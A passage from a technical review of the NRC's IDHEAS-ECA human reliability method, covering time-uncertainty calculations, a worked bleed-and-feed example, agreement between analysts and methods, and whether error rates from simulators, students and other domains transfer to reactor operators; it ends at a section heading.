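The largest weight in the manual is 50, for the effect of poor work prioritization and scheduling on understanding and decisionmaking. It would raise a base HEP from 0.01 to 0.5. Three experts estimated the weight in 2021, and Xing and colleagues require anyone who uses it to document the uncertainty.

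A recovery factor can lower the result just as far. Xing and colleagues allow one only if the crew can redo the task, something would alert them to the error, at least one person is responsible for noticing it, and enough time remains. They suggest no values, because they had not studied recovery thoroughly enough. For the earlier at-power method, experts estimated factors of 2 to 20 for control room crews using well-practiced procedures. A factor of 20 would cut the hose crew's probability from 0.018 to 0.0009. Xing and colleagues caution that the base HEPs and weights already reflect workers checking their own and one another's work, so a recovery factor for the same checks would count them twice.

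### Running out of time

A crew can finish too late even if it makes no mistakes. The time available, T_avail, runs from when the crew receives and acknowledges the cue to act until the action would no longer help. The time required, T_req, covers noticing, understanding, deciding and carrying out the action, as well as the plant's response. For example, if success means cooling the reactor to a certain temperature, T_req includes the time to complete the cooldown, not just to start it.

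Both times vary, so the analyst describes each with a probability distribution:

P_t = P(T_req > T_avail) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F_req(t)] f_avail(t) dt

Here f_avail(t) is the probability density of the time available, and F_req(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by time *t*. The formula computes the probability that the crew needs longer than each possible deadline, then averages these probabilities over all the deadlines.

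Xing and colleagues recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required. It has a long upper tail, which suits a group in which most crews take a similar time and a few take much longer. If the time available is also lognormal, the integral reduces to

P_t = 1 − Φ[ln(M_avail/M_req) / √(σ_avail² + σ_req²)]

M is the median of each time, σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Analysts often express the spread as an error factor (EF), the 95th percentile divided by the median, so σ = ln(EF)/1.645.

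In the manual's worked example, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The formula gives a P_t of 0.0026. Xing and colleagues got 0.0029 from a simulation with a million samples, because they had rounded the parameters first. They then tried other distributions for the time available:

| Time available | P_t |
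|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The last four distributions have practically the same median and 95th percentile, yet the Weibull result is almost nine times the lognormal one. This is because the distributions assign different probabilities to very short available times. The 5th percentile is about 23 minutes for the Weibull distribution and about 26 for the lognormal. Xing and colleagues say there is too little information to recommend a distribution for the time available, and they suggest starting with the lognormal and testing the others.

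### Why time pressure belongs to P_c

P_t is calculated for a crew working at a normal pace. A feeling of urgency leads to mistakes, so it counts toward P_c instead. Urgency has a weight of 3 for action execution, 2 for detection and understanding, 1.15 for decisionmaking and 1.1 for interteam coordination. If the hose crew felt rushed, their probability of failure would rise from 0.018 to 0.030. Skipping one's own checks to finish sooner is a separate attribute, with a weight of 10 for detection and action execution.

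Calculating P_c and P_t separately distinguishes two problems but leaves out the connection between them. A crew that hurries makes more mistakes and finishes sooner, so P_c should rise while P_t falls. An analyst who adds the weight for time pressure changes only P_c, unless she also shortens her estimate of the time required.

### How much crews differ in speed

The main evidence on the spread of response times comes from simulator experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted several distributions to the completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. Based on this analysis, the IDHEAS-ECA manual gives a default σ of 0.28, equivalent to an error factor of 1.585. An analyst who has only one typical time can treat it as the median and use the default spread. If her estimate is deliberately cautious, she can treat it as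 the 95th percentile and divide by 1.585 to get the median.

NRC staff later analyzed these times with data from the Halden simulator, including the Norwegian and American trials. Chang reports that the spread is large for short control room actions, such as those under 20 minutes, and shrinks as actions get longer. Error factors in the EPRI data reached six. He considers an error factor of two a reasonable bound for long actions.

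The difference between these values is easiest to see when the time available is fixed. The formula then becomes

P_t = 1 − Φ[1.645 × ln(T_avail/M_req) / ln(EF)]

Suppose the crew has exactly twice the median time required, for example 40 minutes for a 20-minute action:

| Error factor | P_t |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (the manual's worked example) | Less than one in a billion |
| 1.585 (default) | 0.007 |
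| 2 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.26 |

If the deadline is twice the median time, an error factor of 2 puts it at the 95th percentile, so one crew in 20 is late. With an error factor of 6, crews differ more and about one in four is late. To bring P_t down to 0.01, the time available would have to be 2.7 times the median in the first case and almost 13 times in the second.

Chang's interim advice for conventional risk assessments is to use a fixed time available, because there is little information about how that time varies. The operators' own actions can also change it, for example when they adjust the flow of feedwater. Xing and colleagues warn that a fixed value makes P_t too low, and in their example it reduces P_t by a factor of 22. The size of the reduction depends on the spread of the time required. With the default spread, the same example would give a P_t of 0.074 for a fixed time available and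 0.085 for a variable one. Using a fixed value therefore understates P_t most when the analyst has also assumed that all crews work at nearly the same speed.

Chang reports little data of any kind for work outside the control room. The default spread comes from control room actions, and Xing and colleagues caution that it may make P_t too low elsewhere. Yet their example of estimating the time to set up a portable generator uses an even narrower spread. In it, half the crews finish within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40, which gives an error factor of only 1.33. The numbers are hypothetical, but an analyst who followed the example for a real field task could easily underestimate P_t.

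*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the distribution in two stages. The analyst starts with the ordinary variation between crews, taken from control room completion times in simulated accidents, and then adjusts it for performance-influencing factors. A factor such as cold could then justifiably enter the calculation twice, because it can both cause mistakes and slow people down.

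In April 2024, the NRC published the research letter RIL 2024-03, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) – Time and Time Uncertainty*. Chang's paper from that October still described practical guidance for calculating P_t as work in progress.

### Slow crews who had made a mistake

Some of the recorded times also don't fit the IDHEAS definition of time required, which is the time a crew needs when it makes no cognitive errors. They come from simulator runs in which the crew made an error and recovered, for example by starting with the wrong procedure and later returning to the right one. Chang notes that the definition would exclude these runs, but the analyses he summarizes include them.

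In an invented case, 90 of 100 crews choose the right procedure and finish in about 20 minutes. The other ten choose the wrong one, correct themselves and finish in 35 minutes. The deadline is 30 minutes, so these ten fail. An analyst who uses all the recorded times gets a P_t of 0.10. If she also enters the wrong choice as a cognitive error with a probability of 0.10, the HEP becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, almost twice the true rate.

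Removing the ten slow runs would fix this only if P_c included their errors. Some of the error rates behind the tables may leave out errors that people corrected. If the source of P_c counted these ten crews as successes because they eventually found the right procedure, removing their times would drop their failures from the calculation. The analyst needs to know how each source treated corrected errors before deciding which times to keep.

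An error factor of six may also overstate how much crews differ in ordinary working speed, because some of the spread could come from mistakes that belong in P_c. Until someone separates the two kinds of run, the P_t of 0.26 in the earlier table is better treated as a warning about short actions than as an estimate for any one of them.

### A complete calculation for bleed and feed

The bleed-and-feed action described at the start can show how P_c and P_t combine. Suppose an analyst treats it as one critical task for a control room crew who have trained for it but rarely perform it. She finds no reason to apply any weights and chooses these base values:

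| Failure mode | Familiarity | Complexity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.001 | None | 0.001 |
| Understanding | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.01 | 0.0045, for moving to another procedure on the basis of a few cues | 0.0145 |
| Action execution | 0.001 | 0.001, for many straightforward steps | 0.002 |

Combining the four gives a P_c of 0.027. With the times from the manual's example, P_t is 0.0029, and the HEP is 1 − 0.973 × 0.997, or 0.030.

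The manual's worksheet for analysts includes sample notes on the uncertainties in a bleed-and-feed analysis. One is that operators may hesitate, which an analyst would enter as competing goals, with a base HEP of 0.14 for decisionmaking. Another is a recovery factor of 2 for detection, which Xing and colleagues say made little difference. The next table applies both to this calculation, along with other changes:

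| Change | P_c | P_t | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Recovery factor of 2 for detection | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Crew feels rushed | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.047 |
| Weibull distribution for time available | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| Default spread for time required (EF 1.585) | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| Crew hesitates | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| EF of 2 for time required | 0.027 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
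| Key readings are misleading | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| EF of 6 for time required | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The spread of the time required affects the result most. Replacing the narrow spread in the manual's example with the manual's own default more than triples the HEP, and the widest spread in the EPRI data raises it twelvefold. The median time required is 20 minutes in every row, so an analyst who recorded only the median could not see the difference.

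Misleading readings have almost as large an effect, because their base HEP for understanding is 0.3. The table also gives 0.3 for decisionmaking, and an analyst who entered it under both would get an HEP of 0.52 instead of 0.32. The lower figure fits the manual's definitions better, because failure of decisionmaking assumes that the crew has understood the situation correctly. Readings that mislead the crew about the state of the plant should therefore count only once, under understanding.

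## What happened when analysts used the method

The NRC, industry analysts and researchers abroad have partly tested whether different analysts get similar results from IDHEAS-ECA and whether the results resemble those of other methods. Nobody appears to have directly compared its predictions with how often people actually fail.

### New probabilities for the NRC's plant models

The NRC's own risk models of American plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, often use one industry-average HEP for an action, whatever the plant or scenario. An NRC working group used IDHEAS-ECA to re-estimate some of these HEPs and published its report, RIL 2024-17, in January 2025. *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events* (Smith, 2025) describes the group's analysis of several of the human failure events that matter most to risk, along with some FLEX actions. The group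 also examined how the new HEPs could affect core damage frequencies and, in two hypothetical cases, a regulatory decision. It recommended improvements to IDHEAS-ECA and its guidance, as well as some changes to HRA that do not depend on the method.

*Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (Hunter, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's first completed example, bleed and feed. The SPAR models give this action a human error probability (HEP) of 0.02 at every pressurized-water reactor. For the base case, the analysts chose a loss of outside power that disables the main feedwater supply, followed by a failure of the backup pumps. They judged that competing signals would make detection harder, which raised the probability of a detection error from 0.0001 to 0.003. They gave understanding and action execution their lowest HEPs and left out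 decisionmaking. With 5 minutes required, 20 minutes available and an error factor of 2, the HEP came to about 0.004, a fifth of the old value.

They also considered a harder scenario, in which another set of pumps might still get water to the steam generators. Operators might then delay bleed and feed, hoping they wouldn't need it. The HEP for this scenario was about 0.04, twice the old value. In the invented accident sequence at the start, an HEP of 0.004 would mean core damage once in 25 million years, and 0.04 would mean once in 2.5 million.

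The next table shows how much the result depends on individual choices. It uses the numbers in the paper, with slightly less rounding.

| Change to the base case | P_c | P_t | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0041 | 0.0005 | 0.0046 |
| Competing signals left out | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| One plant's estimate of 8 minutes required | 0.0041 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Operators may hesitate | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
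| Error factor of 3 for time required | 0.0041 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| Harder scenario | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.044 |

Three of these changes bring the HEP back to about 0.02. Hunter and colleagues considered an error factor of 3 too cautious for the base case, but acknowledged that some people believe operators could hesitate even in that case. The fivefold reduction therefore depends on judgments that another analyst could reasonably make differently.

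Hunter and colleagues found the work demanding, partly because they covered several reactor designs and lacked some plant-specific calculations. The method's developers worked alongside the NRC's risk analysts, so the example shows what the method can produce with expert help, but not whether other analysts would get the same numbers.

### Where the guidance ran out

According to Chang, the working group found the guidance on critical tasks adequate. It needed only one critical task for each action inside the plant's normal accident response, and several for FLEX actions. When choosing failure modes, the group had the most trouble deciding when to leave out understanding and decisionmaking. Each has a minimum human error probability of 0.001, so including either one keeps the result at or above that value unless the analyst also applies a recovery factor.

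Hunter and colleagues left out decisionmaking because the procedure tells operators to start bleed and feed once they understand the situation. Stetkar had already objected to this reasoning in October 2020, when he sent the NRC 98 pages of comments on the February 2020 version of the method. In *Comments on RIL-2020-02* (Stetkar, 2020), he disagreed "very strongly" with advice to treat decisionmaking failures as negligible when a procedure gives a clear instruction. The same guidance told analysts to choose failure modes by the nature of the task, not its circumstances. The quality of the procedure is a circumstance, and IDHEAS has a separate factor for it.

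Stetkar's objection is persuasive. In the NRC's own model of decisionmaking, crews who follow procedures still have to judge which one applies, and in the Norwegian trial many teams were too optimistic because they trusted good procedures. But including decisionmaking for every action would add at least 0.001 to the human error probability of even the simplest prescribed action, so analysts need a rule for when to include it.

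The group also struggled with attributes that have ten levels, because the guidance was not detailed enough for them to choose a level with confidence. The software has values for a few levels and fills in the rest by linear interpolation. If level 1 has an HEP of 0.01 and level 10 has an HEP of 0.1, moving from level 1 to level 2 doubles the HEP to 0.02, while moving from level 9 to level 10 raises it by only 11 percent. A disagreement of one level therefore changes the HEP by the largest percentage at the mild end of the scale. Stetkar could not tell from the 2020 report which attributes had ten-level scales.

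The third problem was counting one circumstance twice. For example, a missing check on someone's work is listed under both staffing and work processes. Double counting may also have occurred in the harder bleed-and-feed scenario, where Hunter and colleagues entered both "goals difficult to prioritize" and emotional stress. The stress could come largely from the conflict between goals. Under the 2020 guidance, analysts were to skip an attribute if one of the three base factors already covered it. Stetkar asked how such overlap could occur if the 20 factors were supposed to be separate.

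In response to the group's questions, the NRC started work on a desktop guide to explain every failure mode and attribute in more detail and make analysts more consistent. Chang expected it to include new simulator data and, if necessary, revised weights. For example, training records show that crews who missed a signal had mostly been relying on their own awareness rather than a procedure, so the guide might need separate HEPs for the two situations. The guide was still in development in October 2024, and the NRC does not appear to have published it since.

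The NRC is also storing the group's analyses for others to consult. Analysts who start from the same worked example will probably agree more often, but they will also repeat any mistake in it.

### What the 2022 version changed

Stetkar's other comments covered most of the method. The table compares five of his main objections with what the NRC did later.

| Objection to the 2020 version | Later position |
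|---|---|
| It has only five failure modes, while the general methodology has many more detailed ones | The 2022 version still has five |
| It lets analysts drop decisionmaking when a procedure is clear | Hunter and colleagues, citing the 2022 version, still did so |
| It gives no uncertainty ranges for base HEPs and weights | In 2024, guidance on HEP uncertainty was still only planned |
| It measures the time available from the start of the event, even if the cue to act comes later | The 2022 version starts at the cue |
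| The software has no lognormal distribution | The 2022 version recommends one, but the software still lacked it when Hunter and colleagues wrote their paper |

Counting the time available from the cue to act, instead of from reactor shutdown, can shorten it considerably. If core damage would occur an hour after shutdown but the cue comes after 40 minutes, the crew has 20 minutes to act instead of 60.

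Stetkar called the missing uncertainty ranges a "fundamental technical deficiency" and wanted the NRC to delay the final version until it had supplied them. The 2020 version left analysts who needed a range for P_c to use their own judgment. He argued that the range should come from the uncertainties in each base HEP and weight. The NRC published the final version in 2022 without resolving the issue.

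He accepted the wish for a shorter list of failure modes, but feared that analysts would consider only the obvious ways to fail. As a compromise, he suggested that they check every processor within a function before choosing its attributes, but still calculate a single probability for the function.

Other comments concerned assumptions that could make results too optimistic. The 2020 guidance suggested that for experienced crews in routine simulator scenarios, every factor except task complexity could stay in its base state. It also allowed analysts to assume adequate staffing because plants meet the minimum requirements. Stetkar pointed out that a fire can demand work in several places at once and leave supervisors short of people. He also wanted analysts to describe everything happening in the plant, including injured colleagues and damage to equipment outside the risk model, because these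 can distract a crew. The bleed-and-feed base case has the pattern that worried him, since its only harmful attribute comes from task complexity.

### Agreement between analysts

The best evidence on agreement between analysts comes from an exercise with an October 2019 draft of the method. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020) describes how three NRC analysts and three from industry applied the draft method to the same events. In one scenario, an earthquake cut off the plant's power. The other two involved using FLEX equipment without an outside disaster, one after a loss of all feedwater and the other after a loss of power. The six analysts' estimates of human error probability were generally within a factor of ten of one another, apart from a few outliers.

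This looks better than the American simulator trial, where estimates for most events differed by a factor of 10 to about 30, but the conditions were much easier. Many of the analysts had visited plants together, and all had the same scenario descriptions, help from FLEX experts and training in the method. They then met at a workshop meant to give them a shared understanding of the scenarios and of how to apply IDHEAS-ECA. The qualitative analysis had been the weakest part of the earlier trials, and here the analysts did much of it together, but their estimates still differed by up to a factor of 10.

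The analysts also judged their HEPs to be credible and consistent with their view of each event. That check can catch gross mistakes, but it cannot show that the numbers are right. The earlier expert estimates for FLEX equipment are not an independent check either, because the NRC staff had used them to adjust some of the method's values.

A better test would have several analysts separately assess the same scenario with the same manual, and would compare the failure modes and attributes they chose as well as their human error probabilities (HEPs). Two analysts can reach the same HEP for different reasons, as happened with SPAR-H.

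Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, offer a little evidence on whether someone outside the development team can reproduce the coding. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, write two scenarios about a burst steam generator tube and analyze them with IDHEAS-ECA. Xing and Chang, two of the method's developers, reviewed the work. The model's analysis drew on considerable knowledge of the plant and its procedures, but it left out the operational narrative, the timeline and the task analysis. It also divided the work into six human failure events, several of which the reviewers would have combined.

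The most relevant disagreement was about the decision to stop pumping emergency cooling water. The model covered three functions but not action execution. The reviewers wanted action execution included and considered errors of understanding and decisionmaking negligible. The NRC working group had found the guidance unclear on this point.

The reviewers also corrected the model for calling the fifth function "teamwork". Hildebrandt and Arigi took the label as a sign that the model had mixed up different HRA methods. But Hunter and colleagues used the same label in a diagram of IDHEAS-ECA in their 2023 slides, which Xing presented, so the NRC's inconsistent terms could also explain the mistake.

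This trial provides little evidence about human analysts. It tested one model, now well behind the best ones, which apparently relied on its training instead of the manual. Hildebrandt and Arigi did not repeat the analysis to check whether the model would give the same results, and nobody calculated human error probabilities.

### Agreement with other methods

The most detailed comparison is with K-HRA, the standard method in South Korea. K-HRA divides errors into diagnosis and execution, and bases the probability of a diagnosis error largely on the time available. In *Differences in HRA Method*, Kim (2026) applied both methods to 22 actions at a plant with a Framatome reactor. The table shows seven of these actions.

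| Action | K-HRA | IDHEAS-ECA | IDHEAS-ECA ÷ K-HRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a damaged steam generator | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Switch to another power source | 0.0082 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| Refill the water storage tank | 0.0052 | 0.0030 | 0.6 |
| Bleed and feed | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.8 |
| Shut down the reactor | 0.0094 | 0.033 | 3.5 |
| Cool down after a tube rupture | 0.0015 | 0.0056 | 3.7 |
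| Shut down the reactor by cutting power at the switchgear or generator sets | 0.0007 | 0.033 | 50 |

IDHEAS-ECA gave the lower HEP for 16 of the 22 actions. For nine actions, the two methods' HEPs differed by more than a factor of ten. Two of the actions have the same name and values, so the 22 are not all independent evidence.

Kim attributes the high IDHEAS-ECA values for shutting down the reactor to stress and the difficulty of the decision, because a mistaken shutdown has consequences of its own. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why IDHEAS-ECA usually gave lower values. In *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, the abstract for the same study, Kim and colleagues suggest that the values were lower because IDHEAS-ECA uses several failure modes for each critical task. This cannot be right, because adding a failure mode to the formula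 can only raise P_c.

The choice of failure modes may still explain the differences, but for the opposite reason. Nine of the IDHEAS-ECA values are below 0.001. Hunter and colleagues put the practical minimum without credit for recovery at 0.001, the lowest HEP for understanding, so Kim's analysis must have either left out both understanding and decisionmaking or applied recovery factors. This group includes eight of the nine actions for which K-HRA and IDHEAS-ECA differ by more than a factor of ten. For one of the eight, K-HRA gives 0.0094 and IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.00054. If the analysis left out understanding, adding it back at its lowest HEP would raise the IDHEAS-ECA value to 0.0015 and cut the difference from a factor of 17 to a factor of 6.

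The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts' choices, even though Kim kept the conditions the same for both methods. Although the two methods agree closely on bleed and feed, Kim's IDHEAS-ECA HEP for that action is more than five times the base-case value that Hunter and colleagues obtained with the same method. Differences between the plants or scenarios may justify this gap, but the choice of attributes could also produce it.

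A Japanese study described in *Human Error, Reliability, Resilience, and Performance* applied THERP, an EPRI method and an IDHEAS method to one action at each of two types of reactor. The methods also gave different HEPs for both actions. Such results show that the choice of method affects the estimate, but not which method is more accurate. K-HRA takes its diagnosis curve from THERP, so even close agreement between those two could come from that shared curve.

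### Agreement with observed failures

The Norwegian and American trials took place before IDHEAS-ECA existed. The NRC working group, the FLEX exercise and Kim's study all compared estimates with other estimates.

The Norwegian results for bleed and feed do not show which of the new HEPs is right. Hunter and colleagues count a failure only if the crew does not act before core damage, and by that standard all ten Norwegian crews succeeded in both the easy and the hard version. That result would be unsurprising under either HEP, because ten crews would all succeed about two-thirds of the time if the true HEP were 0.04 and 96 percent of the time if it were 0.004.

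A useful test would need many more runs. If the HEP were 0.04, a streak of about 75 successful crews would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so a streak that long would make the value implausible. Ruling out the old value of 0.02 would take about 150 crews, and ruling out 0.004 about 750. No simulator study of a single accident is likely to be that large.

Testing the failure modes separately would be easier, because one simulator run contains many detections, diagnoses and actions. The NRC's SACADA database already has thousands of records of these. Analysts could predict the error rates for combinations of attributes and then compare them with what crews did. The test would have to use records that the NRC had not used to set the base HEPs and weights. It would cover mainly control room work, not FLEX actions elsewhere on the site.

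## Whether error rates transfer between domains

IDHEAS-DATA uses the errors of pilots, drivers and students to estimate how often reactor operators fail. This works only if the coding captures everything about a job that affects its error rate. Stated exactly, the transfer assumption is that for a given failure mode and a given set of attributes, the domain makes no further difference:

P(error | failure mode, attributes, domain) = P(error | failure mode, attributes)

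Two domains can have the same error rates under the same conditions and still have different overall error rates. In a hypothetical example, people in every workplace make errors in 1 percent of uninterrupted tasks and 5 percent of interrupted ones. A workplace where 10 percent of tasks are interrupted has an overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. One where 60 percent are interrupted has an overall rate of 3.4 percent. Someone who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the rates for each condition do not transfer.

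Workplaces can also have the same total error rate when the rates for interrupted and uninterrupted tasks don't transfer between them. If 60 percent of tasks in a third workplace are interrupted, and the error rates are 0.5 percent without interruption and 2 percent with it, the total is again 1.4 percent.

Applying a weight in another domain only requires that the factor multiply the error rate by the same amount there, which is a weaker assumption than equal error rates. Suppose interruptions raise the error rate from 1 to 5 percent in a laboratory and from 0.2 to 1 percent in a plant. The weight is 5 in both places. The NRC uses experiments mainly for weights, so some of its numbers could be sound even if base human error probabilities do not carry over.

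### The theory of transportability

Statisticians face the same problem when they apply a trial's results from one population to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call it transportability and describe when a causal effect found in experiments also holds in a population that researchers can only observe. They use a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and markers for whatever differs between the two populations.

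If the recorded attributes account for every route by which the population could affect the outcome, the result transfers by this formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here *y* is an error, do(*x*) means that the experimenter sets condition *x*, *z* is the recorded attributes, and the star marks the new population. With the task as *x* and interruption as *z*, this is the calculation that gave 1.4 and 3.4 percent. In an example from *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the populations differ in age distribution, so *z* is age.

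An HRA analyst's problem is easier in one respect because she describes a single scenario. She knows which attributes apply, so she does not need to know how common they are. But she still needs the error rate for those attributes to be the same in both domains.

The theory shows what follows from a causal diagram, but it cannot establish whether the diagram is right, because the diagram comes from expert knowledge. According to *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016), researchers should include every path between population and outcome that they cannot rule out. A diagram for pilots and plant operators would then need paths for how employers select staff, how colleagues check work and how researchers count errors. IDHEAS has attributes for some of these, but published studies often do not report them.

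### The case for transfer

The main argument for transfer is that people use the same mental processes in every job. A person who has to remember too many items will forget some, whether they are altitudes or pressures. Xing and colleagues argue that analysts can extend the IDHEAS methods to new situations because the methods are centered on people. This makes it plausible that the same attributes matter in every domain, but not that their effects are the same size.

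The NRC has also reported that results from experiments and simulators were consistent. But in the one calculation its staff show in full, they first divided many of the rates by 5 or 10 to allow for differences in conditions, and corrections that large can make quite different rates look similar.

Some better evidence comes from comparing two kinds of simulator. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's Human Reliability Data Extraction (HuREX) database records errors by licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which replicate real control rooms. Idaho National Laboratory has a much simpler simulator, the Rancor Microworld, which one person runs on a laptop. Park, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources*, scored the complexity of procedure-based tasks in both kinds of simulator, using features such as the number of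 actions and the amount of information.

When the score rose from 4 to 5, the fitted chance of an error rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in the full-scope simulator and from about 0.2 to 0.6 on Rancor. Students and licensed operators on Rancor had nearly identical curves. The curves agreed well for wrong actions, but for omissions they depended on who did the task. Park and colleagues define the fitted value as the chance that errors occur in a given task setting, which they distinguish from an HEP. The result supports a common effect of complexity within nuclear simulators, but it does not show that a pilot's error rate applies to a plant.

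### Simulators against maintenance records

Chang's preliminary comparisons found differences between simulator and maintenance data that "cannot be neglected". He gave no figures, but published counts suggest how large the differences are. In the HuREX simulator data, crews made 37 errors in 2,762 operations of simple controls, or 1.3 percent. The German maintenance records include one error in 490 circuit-breaker operations and one in 1,470 valve operations. The simulator rate is about 7 times the circuit-breaker rate and 20 times the valve rate.

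The transfer assumption could hold despite this gap. The Korean crews were mostly handling simulated accidents and the German workers were doing maintenance, so the attributes differ. The counting also differs, because HuREX includes errors that crews later corrected, while the German records contain only events that plants had to report. Corrections during the simulator runs explain little of the gap, since crews in digital control rooms corrected only 10 of 77 execution errors. But maintenance workers may have had days to find a mistake before anyone reported it.

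The German rates also differ greatly from one another, although most of the tasks involve action execution. The table gives 90 percent ranges from the same Bayesian estimate as before, with a Jeffreys prior.

| Task | Errors | Plain rate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate a circuit breaker | 1 in 490 | 0.2% | 0.04–0.8% |
| Connect a test cable | 1 in 33 | 3% | 0.5–11% |
| Transport a fuel assembly | 1 in 7 | 14% | 2.6–44% |

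The highest plain rate is 70 times the lowest. Sampling noise could explain the difference between neighboring rows, because their ranges overlap. The ranges for the circuit breaker and the fuel assembly don't overlap. If all three tasks shared the pooled rate of 3 errors in 530 attempts, the chance of any error in seven transports would be only about 4 percent.

But that calculation ignores that only tasks with at least one failure entered the records. If every task had a true error rate of 1 in 490, about one in 70 of the tasks performed seven times would fail at least once and enter the records. If the plants had enough rare tasks, the whole spread could arise without any real difference in error rates. Even a real difference would not be evidence against transfer, because a task that workers have done only seven times is unfamiliar, and IDHEAS has a factor for unfamiliarity. The spread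 does rule out borrowing a rate based on the failure mode alone.

### Students and licensed operators

Idaho National Laboratory has compared populations and settings directly in its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP). Licensed operators are scarce and full-scope simulators are expensive, so the laboratory wants to learn what it can from students on simple simulators. Besides Rancor, it uses the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which is more complicated and models a Westinghouse plant. The students came from a nuclear engineering department in South Korea, and the operators worked at Korean plants.

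Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, reported the following averages for 36 students and 36 operators:

| Simulator | Students | Operators | Students ÷ operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 0.95% | 0.59% | 1.6 |
| CNS | 1.68% | 0.51% | 3.3 |

The transfer assumption is consistent with students making more errors, because training is one of the 20 factors. But if inexperience has a fixed weight, its effect should be about the same on both simulators, and here it is twice as large on one as on the other (p = 0.021 for the interaction).

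The cause is less clear than the averages suggest. The NRC later published the underlying counts in research letter RIL 2024-05, *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024). Students made 78 errors in 8,307 opportunities on Rancor (0.94 percent) and 86 in 9,048 on CNS (0.95 percent). Operators made 54 in 8,368 on Rancor (0.65 percent) and 28 in 9,360 on CNS (0.30 percent). The students' error rates were again about 1.5 and 3 times the operators'. In these totals, however, students did about equally well on both simulators, and operators did better on CNS, the more complicated one. Yang and colleagues may have averaged the rates of separate runs instead of pooling the errors, which would give short runs more influence.

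RIL 2024-05 also makes it possible to compare licensed operators across all three simulators, task by task.

| Task | Full-scope (HuREX) | CNS | Rancor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an indicator | 19 of 9,572 (0.2%) | 10 of 1,786 (0.6%) | 0 of 1,417 |
| Move to another procedure step | 4 of 71 (5.6%) | 6 of 3,038 (0.2%) | 15 of 982 (1.5%) |
| Operate a simple control | 37 of 2,762 (1.3%) | 8 of 1,041 (0.8%) | 2 of 1,323 (0.2%) |
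| Adjust a control continually | 29 of 556 (5.2%) | 1 of 128 (0.8%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |
| All tasks | 189 of 31,962 (0.6%) | 28 of 9,360 (0.3%) | 54 of 8,368 (0.6%) |

The totals for the full-scope simulator and Rancor are almost equal only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Operators on Rancor made far fewer errors with simple controls and far more with controls that needed continual adjustment. For these continually adjusted controls, the 90 percent ranges are 3.8 to 6.9 percent for the full-scope simulator, 0.1 to 3.0 percent for CNS and 24 to 47 percent for Rancor, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

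The usual attributes do not explain them either. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, rate Rancor as simpler than CNS in systems, tasks and interface, and about equal in procedures, training, stress and familiarity. An analyst who coded those ratings would predict fewer errors on Rancor, but for continual adjustment Rancor had about 45 times as many. Either something unrecorded made the task harder, or the same label covers different work on the two simulators. Differences in content certainly matter for procedure steps, because Rancor's procedures send people to another step more often than real ones do.

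Park and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the error rates in SHEEP and HuREX differed by no more than about sixty times. The largest gap was for wrong actions in continual adjustment, where the rate was 50 percent for students and 0.85 percent in the full-scope simulator. But Park and colleagues' own counts for the full-scope simulator, 9 errors in 556, give a rate of 1.6 percent, as does RIL 2024-05. That reduces the gap to about 31 times, which is still large for nominally the same task.

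The kinds of error also differed. Crews on the full-scope simulator made 131 omissions and 58 wrong actions, while operators on Rancor made 16 omissions and 38 wrong actions. Many of the wrong actions on Rancor were rule violations, such as going on to the next step before the reactor had reached the required level. IDHEAS-DATA codes both omitted and wrong control actions as failures of action execution, so a row in the database would not show this difference.

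The effect of automation also suggests that weights depend on the population. On Rancor, Park and colleagues report that students' error probability was 4.1 times higher on tasks with automatic control than on manual ones. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic system raised the power. Operators' error probability was 1.7 times higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The students' result met only a 90 percent confidence level, so the two groups may differ less than these figures suggest.

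A later SHEEP experiment gives more reason to think error rates transfer. As students repeated the tasks, their accuracy approached that of operators. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from lack of practice, which a coder could record, rather than from a fixed difference.

### What counts as an error, and who was checking

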